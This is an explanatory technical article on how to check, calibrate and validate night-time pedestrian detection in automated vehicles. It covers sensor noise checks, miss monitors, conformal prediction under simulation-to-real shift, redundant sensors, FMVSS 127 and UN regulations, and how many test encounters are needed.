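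Developers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores with labelled images, but those images have to match the conditions on the road. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a change of conditions can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the kind and size of object. Even successful recalibration doesn't restore lost detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate.

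### Checks on the sensor

A system can also check its camera without using the detector. Many sensors have shielded pixels at the edge, which an opaque layer keeps permanently dark. Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows with ten shielded pixels each, a read noise of 2 electrons and a row noise of 0.5 electrons. Averaging all the shielded pixels gives the black level to within about 0.03 electrons, so a black-level error of 0.3 electrons stands out clearly.

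The same pixels can be used to measure the strength of the stripes. Read noise alone would give the ten-pixel row averages a variance of 0.4, but row noise raises it to 0.65. Removing the stripes is harder because read noise gives each row's average an error of 0.63 electrons, so subtracting the average would replace the original stripes with stronger ones. With 100 shielded pixels per row, the error would be 0.2 electrons and the subtraction would weaken the stripes.

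Unlike the edge pixels, stored dark frames show the fixed pattern and noisy pixels across the whole sensor. *Low-energy single-electron detector with sub-micron resolution* (2025) describes this practice in a laboratory, where physicists averaged 200 frames taken with the electron source off, measured how much each pixel varied, and rejected detections close to the most extreme pixels. A car camera could use stored dark frames, but without a shutter it can't easily record new ones on the road, so the stored frames won't show charge traps that have appeared since.

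A temperature sensor helps the system select the right dark frame and shows when the chip is hotter than it was during calibration. The system can also measure noise in live images by subtracting consecutive frames where nothing moves, then compare that noise with the range used in training. It has to do this for row and patch averages as well as single pixels, because faint stripes hardly show in single pixels.

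Finally, the system can convert the stored values to electrons per pixel. An overlooked person could be anywhere on the road ahead, so the system should do this separately for each part of the road rather than for the whole image. Flare can make the result misleading, because scattered light from headlights raises the estimate while making a person harder to see.

| Check | Mismatch it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
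|---|---|---|
| Light-shielded pixels | Black-level error, stronger read noise, stripes, average dark current | Errors confined to the rest of the sensor, changes in shot noise |
| Stored dark frames | Fixed pattern and noisy pixels known at the time of recording | Later defects, or a pattern changed by heat |
| Sensor temperature | Operation outside the calibrated temperature range | Wrong gain, new charge traps, stripes |
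| Measured noise | Wrong gain, excess noise, unexpected smoothing | Shared errors, if measured only at single pixels |
| Electrons per pixel | Light below the range used in training or testing | Stripes, fixed pattern, flare, low contrast |

Most of these checks need raw sensor values, so they can't be run on a sealed camera that outputs only processed images. A system that passes them all can still miss people, because even a camera that works properly can't reveal a person who doesn't stand out from the road.

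### Detecting unfamiliar input and predicting misses

Another approach is to compare the detector's internal responses to an image with its responses to training images, and to flag the image as unfamiliar if they differ too much. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this on a lidar detector, measuring each frame's distance from the 50 most similar training frames in which the detector had missed nothing. They scored the method by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random frame with a miss has a larger distance than a random frame without one. The method scored 0.617, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

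The weak result makes sense, because an unusual truck can be easy to detect, while a system can miss a pedestrian on a familiar street. With simulated training, the alarm may also sound constantly if the real camera's noise differs slightly from the simulated noise in every frame. Raising the alarm's threshold to stop this could make it miss the frames that matter.

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a network to predict misses directly from the detector's internal responses over four frames. It reached an AUROC of 0.704. Using the detector's highest confidence score to predict misses did worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and one of them usually gets a high score.

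Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built a similar monitor for cameras and tested it on BDD100K, a varied set of driving images. With one detector, the AUROC was 0.716 and the monitor failed to flag 3.1% of the frames with misses. With another, the figures were 0.805 and 13.2%. *LFA* does not report the false-alarm rate. This makes the 3.1% hard to judge, because a monitor could reach 0% by flagging every frame.

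### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer wants to find at least 90% of pedestrians in the dark and has 99 labelled ones who were not in the training images. The engineer records the confidence of the best matching box for each one, then sets the detector's threshold at the 90th highest value. If the next pedestrian comes from the same conditions, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

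The argument holds for any network and any shape of noise, but it requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Choosing a threshold also can't recover missing detections, so if the network draws no box for ten or more of the 99 pedestrians, no threshold above zero can provide the guarantee.

Researchers also apply the method to box positions. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes splitting the permitted error between the four coordinates, so a 10% limit becomes 2.5% for each. This gives a margin around a detected person but doesn't help with people the detector misses.

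Simulated images can break exchangeability. If stripes in the real camera's images lower the detector's confidence in faint pedestrians, more of those pedestrians fall below a threshold set on simulated images without stripes. The software still displays a 90% guarantee, and its output doesn't show that the guarantee is false.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured such a failure in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. Their network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, and a method called conformal prediction then produces a set of possible answers. They calibrated this method on computer-generated images and tested it on photographs of a model spacecraft. The set was supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but it did so in only 80.4% of photographs in diffuse light and 66.0% in direct light.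 The set looked valid but excluded the true answer in 8.0% of the diffuse-light photographs and 18.1% of the direct-light ones. In the remaining failures the set was empty, which at least gives a warning.

With a guarantee of 80%, coverage fell to 31.2% and 10.6% in the two kinds of light, but with a guarantee of 95% it exceeded 96% in both. A developer who checked only the 95% setting would have concluded that the guarantee carried over to real images.

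Chenni and colleagues then used another network to make the calibration images look like the photographs, keeping the original labels. This raised coverage at the 90% setting to between 92% and 94% and reduced silent failures to about 3%. The network had learned from unlabelled photographs in the same collection as the test images, which favours the method. The paper's lower bound on real coverage is the promised coverage minus the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores. If that distance is 15 percentage points, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 75%. Measuring the distance requires labelled real images, which simulation was supposed to replace.

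A guarantee calibrated on real images can also fail if the mix of conditions changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that coverage can fail for individual classes and when class proportions change. The same can happen with pedestrians in different light. If 80% of the calibration pedestrians are well lit, a detector that finds 99% of them and 54% of those in the dark reaches 90% overall, but on an unlit road it would find only 54%. Calibrating separately for each range of electrons per pixel would avoid this, but it requires enough labelled people in every range.

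### Do other sensors miss the same people?

Once a system detects signs that its camera is unreliable, it can rely more on other sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if two independent sensing systems each fail with probability p, both fail at once with probability p². Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million.

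Separate systems' errors are often not independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained separate networks on simple image collections and found a correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of even the most dissimilar networks. With that correlation, the two systems in the example would fail together about once in 1,700 cases, or 600 times as often as the formula for independent systems predicts. Feeding the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

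In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same real driving scenes and recorded which objects each one found. The table shows their results converted to miss rates in percent.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9 | 50.8 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
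| All objects, 0–10 metres | 18.7 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All objects, 10–30 metres | 42.5 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 19.7 |

Cao and colleagues also counted an object as missed if its box was badly placed, so these rates overstate how many objects went completely unnoticed. But even at short range, both sensors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their misses were independent. One shared cause is occlusion, as when a parked van hides a child from both sensors. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that occlusion affected all the camera and lidar detectors it examined.

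These totals combine day and night, so they don't show whether the sensors fail independently in the dark. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should increase the camera's misses much more than the lidar's. Rain or fog at night can still impair both.

Radar is largely immune to poor lighting (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*), and *RICCARDO* (2025) reports that adding it significantly improved a camera detector at night. Radar works much less well as a replacement for the camera. According to *TransCAR* (2023), the radar in a widely used driving dataset missed 78% of pedestrians and 36% of cars, partly because of its narrow vertical field of view and coarse angular resolution. Newer radars may do better.

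Thermal cameras record heat, so they don't need headlights, but a person can still blend into a warm background. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studied infrared images of people taken from drones and found the largest confidence errors where people stood out least from their surroundings. This is evidence of a weakness in thermal cameras, but it doesn't show how often thermal and ordinary cameras miss the same person.

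Slowing down helps whichever sensors the car has. Slowing from 48 to 30 km/h on dry asphalt halves the stopping distance to about 13 metres, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. The car can then still stop in time if it detects a person later, when they are better lit and larger in the image. If slowing down is not enough, Keser and Knoll mention asking the driver to take over or performing a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

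### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor shows what such a fallback would cost. Their test covers 6,019 lidar frames from 50 minutes of driving. In 918 frames, the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres in a corridor ahead of the car. Suppose the car slows down whenever the monitor flags a frame. Their published rates give these counts:

| Share of miss frames flagged | Miss frames left unflagged | False alarms | Share of all frames flagged |
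|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 28% |
| 80% | 184 | 2,561 | 55% |
| 90% | 92 | 3,275 | 68% |
| 95% | 46 | 3,872 | 79% |

Going from 80% to 90% flags 92 more miss frames but adds 714 false alarms, or about eight per additional miss frame. Going from 90% to 95% adds 13 per additional miss frame. Thirteen false alarms are worth accepting if the vehicle only eases off the accelerator and the missed object is a pedestrian, but if it brakes hard in traffic, each false alarm can itself cause a crash.

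At the 95% setting, the car would drive slowly in about four out of five frames and still get no warning in 46 frames where the detector missed an object. A developer might reasonably set a lower speed for every unlit road instead, and use the monitor only to slow the car further. Developers would have to measure the rates again for a camera at night, because this monitor was used with a lidar detector in mixed conditions and treated a missed parked truck the same as a missed pedestrian.

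## What evidence would justify relying on such a system where safety is at stake?

A car can't reliably detect its own misses, so before selling it, the developer has to show that misses will be rare. US rules for automatic brakes set fixed track tests. New UN rules for driverless vehicles instead require a written argument that the vehicle is safe, backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

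### Standards for hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when no component is broken, such as a network missing a person in the dark while the camera works as designed. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a dark coat on an unlit road, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training and test data. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They describe a process and leave numerical targets to the manufacturer.

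On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell (briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). They must also keep monitoring their vehicles after sale (summary in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). In March, the Japanese co-chair of the UN working group said that the drafts rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (session report, quoted by GlobalAutoRegs).

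UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". Credible here means accurate enough for the particular conclusion the manufacturer draws from the simulation. The UN's draft guidance on the rules covers simulation credibility, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it for revision before a September 2026 session. The European Union has had a similar requirement since 2022 in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving.

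The published summaries of the UN rules mention no limit on errors in simulated camera noise. An assessor may therefore accept a simulator without row noise as credible unless they think to ask about that noise.

The rules also don't apply everywhere yet. Autonomous Vehicle International expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, but the United States would first have to turn them into national law. In January, the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

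### Tests in darkness under FMVSS 127

The US standard for automatic brakes, FMVSS 127, applies to cars and light trucks with a human driver. Its legal text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes three tests in the dark with an adult dummy:

| Position of the dummy | Speed of the car in km/h | Speed of the dummy in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 10–60 | 5 |
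| Standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 | 0 |
| Walking ahead of the car in the same direction | 10–65 | 5 |

Each test is run with low beams and again with high beams. The car must warn the driver, then brake by itself in time to avoid touching the dummy. These are physical tests, and the standard doesn't mention simulation, so it sets no requirement for simulated noise.

A physical test has a great advantage because the camera's noise is real, however the developer trained the network. But the standard defines darkness as at most 0.2 lux on the road, roughly the light of a full moon, excluding the car's own lights. Most of the light on the dummy comes from the headlights, so two cars can pass the same test even if their cameras collect very different numbers of electrons per pixel.

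The dark tests also leave out many of the conditions that make people hard to see. They take place on a dry road without rain or fog, and no other vehicle may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, which rules out an oncoming car in the next lane. The child dummy, which steps out from behind parked cars, appears only in daylight. The air temperature must be between 0 and 40 °C, but the tests do not require a hot sensor.

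False braking gets even less attention. The standard tests for it only in daylight, when the car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. A carmaker could therefore pass the dark tests by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, and the tests would not measure how often the car then brakes for nothing at night. False braking is dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes an open investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, which are too heavy for FMVSS 127, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

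The standard requires the system to warn the driver of malfunctions, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor. A clean camera that collects too few electrons isn't malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, so this requirement probably doesn't help much with misses caused by noise.

The current text of NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule requires most new vehicles to comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031 (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). It cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The extension is a proposal, although Land Line describes it as settled, and NHTSA is also asking for comments on technical changes (Reuters, in Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs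 automobiles jusqu'en 2031*).

The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025 to challenge the whole standard, and the court suspended the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The group objects in particular to the requirement to avoid hitting vehicles ahead at up to 100 km/h, which has little to do with darkness.

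### Why a simulator can suit planning but not perception

People who test automated cars already treat simulated camera images with caution. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine of them, from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged a simulator by what it was used for, and thought one good enough for testing planning or control could still be unsuitable for testing perception.

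Planning software decides when to brake or steer, and a simulator can test it without any images by supplying a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. A detector, however, receives pixels, so any error in the simulated light, lens, sensor or image processing can change its output. For example, row noise of half an electron may prevent a detector from finding a pedestrian, but it doesn't affect a planner that is given the pedestrian's correct position.

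Interviewees named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the effects that are expensive or difficult to simulate faithfully. They also pointed out that perception errors carry over into planning. A test that gives the planner perfect positions therefore shows only how the car behaves when its detector makes no mistakes. A chief engineer at a Chinese carmaker added that it is hard even to judge how realistic simulated images and lidar data are. Newer techniques build simulated scenes from real recordings, but they still have trouble with materials and reflections.

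According to a senior engineer at a British technology company, developers usually shrink a network and convert it to run on the car's computer, and the converted version may behave differently from the original. A detector that passed every laboratory test therefore needs testing again in its converted form.

None of the interviewees reported an established way to decide when test scenes are realistic enough, or a generally effective way to define "safe enough". Some companies release software in stages and set a mileage target for each stage. But mileage is a poor measure of safety in the dark, because a million kilometres of mostly daytime driving may include very few people on unlit roads.

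Song and colleagues drew seven of their nine interviewees from existing contacts and did not inspect any company's tests. Their study is good evidence of what experienced testers worry about, but it can't show how often a simulator has misled them.

### Should simulated images count as safety evidence?

The case for simulation is strongest where real tests would be dangerous or impractically slow. A simulation can test how the system responds when a child runs in front of a car at night, without putting a child at risk. It can also repeat one scene at fifty light levels, or run the same ten thousand scenes after every software update.

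Simulated images also have exact labels, which matter in the dark because a person labeling real images may overlook the same pedestrian that the detector misses. The miss is then not counted, and the detector looks safer than it is. Real test images need some other record of where people were, such as a long exposure, a lidar scan or, in staged scenes, the actors' script.

The argument for requiring real data is that it can reveal errors nobody thought to simulate. Bhatt and Kaiser noticed the iPhone's hidden smoothing only when they compared calibrated noise with real photographs. Even a perfect noise model would not have predicted the failures with reflective workwear in ADAC's tests. Vassilev and colleagues consider simulated data alone insufficient for training in high-risk settings.

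Validating the simulation against real images helps, but how much it establishes depends on how large a difference is allowed. Suppose a developer has shown that simulated and real miss rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points. A detector that misses 0.1% of people in simulated images might still miss 5.1% in real ones. Showing that the difference is at most half a point would take about 3,400 matched pairs of real and simulated people at each light level, even if the detector's results differed within only 1% of pairs. It would be easier to measure the miss rate on real people directly.

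Simulated images are therefore most useful for finding weaknesses and comparing versions of a detector, and least useful for proving a low miss rate:

| Claim | What simulated images can contribute | Real evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection gets worse below a certain light level | Good evidence, if gain and exposure behave as in the real camera | Spot checks at several light levels |
| A new software version is no worse than the old one | A fast first check on many scenes | The same real test images for both versions |
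| The car stops for a child who runs out at night | A warning if the simulated detector fails | Track tests with a dummy |
| The detector misses fewer than 1% of people | No proof by themselves | Hundreds of independent encounters |
| The noise model leaves out nothing important | None | Dark frames and night images from production cameras |

A detector can fail in simulation without having a real weakness, as the effect of gain showed in tests by Pais and colleagues. Developers should therefore try to reproduce a simulated failure with a real camera before redesigning the detector.

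### A validation procedure

The following procedure combines evidence on noise, simulation and detection. No standard prescribes it, and it has no track record as a whole.

1. Write down the claim before testing. It should name the camera and software version, the range of electrons per pixel, the distance at which the car must detect a person, the confidence threshold, and the highest acceptable rates of misses and false alarms.
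2. Calibrate several production cameras at every gain setting the car uses and across the full range of chip temperatures. Measure each camera's gain, black level, read noise, row noise, fixed pattern and dark current.
3. Simulate dark frames and compare them with new real ones that played no part in the calibration. Compare single pixels, neighbouring pixels, row averages, patches the size of a distant person and averages over many frames. Then do the same with evenly lit frames, because a dark frame can't reveal an error in the shot noise. If the network receives finished pictures, repeat the comparison after image processing.
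4. Photograph people in the dark with short and long exposures, and simulate the short exposures from the long ones. Run the detector on both versions, in the form that the car will use, and compare misses and false alarms.
5. Test the detector on real images of people, streets and nights that were absent from the training images. Report the results separately by light level, distance and size in the image, and include empty roads to count false alarms.
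6. Test the complete car on a track at night. Include dummies in dark and reflective clothing, wet roads and oncoming headlights.
7. Repeat the affected steps after any change to the sensor, the image processing or the network, and keep checking cameras in operation for noise outside the tested range.

The detection distance in step 1 should be based on the car's stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues count perception as safe only if the detectors' average confidence is above a threshold while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance. Stopping distance depends on the road surface as well as the speed, so a detector that finds everyone at 30 metres could pass at 48 km/h on dry asphalt and fail on wet asphalt.

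Testing five cameras is enough to find a problem that most units share, but not one that affects only a few. If five randomly chosen cameras are all good, up to 45% of production could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that no more than 5% are faulty takes 59 randomly chosen cameras, all of them good. A carmaker could fully calibrate a handful of cameras and take only a few dark frames from every camera that leaves the factory.

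In step 3, the limit on the simulation's error should apply mainly to patches of pixels, because errors shared by many pixels are hard to detect in a single pixel. One dark frame with 1,000 rows is enough to measure the strength of the row noise to within about 2%, but separating the fixed pattern from random noise takes hundreds of frames at each setting.

Which steps the developer must repeat depends on what changed. A new sensor or a software update that smooths raw images inside the camera requires repeating steps 2 to 6. After a change to later processing, such as stronger sharpening, the developer can start at step 3. A retrained network needs steps 4 to 6, even if its average score has improved, because it may handle noise differently from the old one.

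### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the people it encounters and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it detects everyone in n encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 1% miss rate has just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A developer who observes no misses in 300 encounters can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after n encounters without a miss is 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such encounters.

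Every miss makes the test longer:

| Misses observed | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose how many encounters to test and how many misses to allow before the test starts. Extending the test after each miss until the result looks good enough would give an unsafe detector several chances to pass.

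Good detectors can also fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300 people. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Video frames from the same encounter are not independent tests. A detector that finds a person in one frame will probably find the same person in the next. At 30 frames per second, ten one-second encounters give 300 frames, but if all the frames of an encounter succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten results. Ten encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

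Encounters can depend on each other in less obvious ways. Three hundred encounters with the same actor in the same coat mainly test how the detector handles that coat. If all 300 take place on one cool night, they provide little evidence of how it performs when the sensor is hot. The 1% bound holds only for the mix of people, places and conditions from which the developer drew the encounters.

FMVSS 127 was not meant to measure a miss rate, and it requires too few tests to do so. Its three dark scenarios, each with two headlight settings, make six combinations. If the outcomes were independent, a car that passed once in each could still fail up to 39% of the time, at 95% confidence. NHTSA may test at any speed in the permitted range, so a carmaker has a reason to run many more tests, but the standard sets no minimum number.

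The number of test encounters grows quickly when the developer separates results by condition. Four light levels, three distances and two sizes of person make 24 groups, which at 300 encounters each require 7,200 encounters. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have less than one chance in a thousand of detecting the person every time. A more practical plan uses 1,000 encounters per group and allows up to four misses in each. Passing would still show a miss rate below 1% in every group, and the same detector would have a 92% chance of passing.

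This plan requires 24,000 real encounters. If each test car meets five people a night on unlit roads, 50 cars would need 96 nights, assuming the encounters are spread evenly over the groups. In practice they won't be, and the developer will have to stage many of the darkest and most distant ones. This is expensive but feasible for a carmaker. A miss rate of 0.1% in every group would require 240,000 encounters.

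The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a system never brakes falsely in 300 hours of night driving, its true rate of false braking could still be as high as about one event per 100 hours. At that rate, some drivers would experience false braking every year.

### Driver aids, driverless vehicles and robots

An acceptable miss rate depends on what happens after a miss. In an ordinary car, automatic braking backs up the driver. Suppose a driver overlooks one in 1,000 people in the car's path at night, and the brake misses 10% of those. Together they miss one person in 10,000. A driverless car's perception as a whole would need a miss rate of 0.01% to do equally well on its own. Showing this directly in tests would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

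The comparison makes the driver aid look somewhat better than it is, because the people drivers overlook are often hard for cameras to detect too. If the brake misses half of these people instead of 10%, the car fails to react to one person in 2,000. A brake that works on most people but fails on those in dark coats may therefore prevent fewer crashes than its average miss rate suggests. Its developer should test it on the people drivers tend to overlook.

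The rules partly reflect this difference. FMVSS 127 requires a set of track tests, after which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN rules for driverless vehicles require much broader evidence and continued monitoring, but the manufacturer has to argue that the evidence is sufficient. A good safety case for perception at night would include fixed tests in the dark and a miss rate measured at stated numbers of electrons per pixel.

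Requirements can be looser for a slow machine in a controlled place. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot may work adequately with a lower confidence threshold than a car at higher speed. According to the stopping formula they use for cars, a vehicle moving at 5 km/h on a dry surface stops within about 1.5 metres. A person that close fills much of the image, and a warehouse can switch on more lights. But a robot that works among people all day encounters them far more often than a car on an empty road, so the same miss rate would produce more dangerous situations.

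Neither FMVSS 127 nor the UN rules cover drones or warehouse robots. Their developers can use the same calculations, but they have to define an encounter to suit the task. For example, a drone that searches for missing people at night can fly over an area twice. A person in dark clothes under a tree will probably be just as hard to see the second time, so the developer should count both flights as one encounter and measure how often the drone misses the person on both. A drone that misses 20% of people on each flight would miss 4% on both only if the misses were independent.
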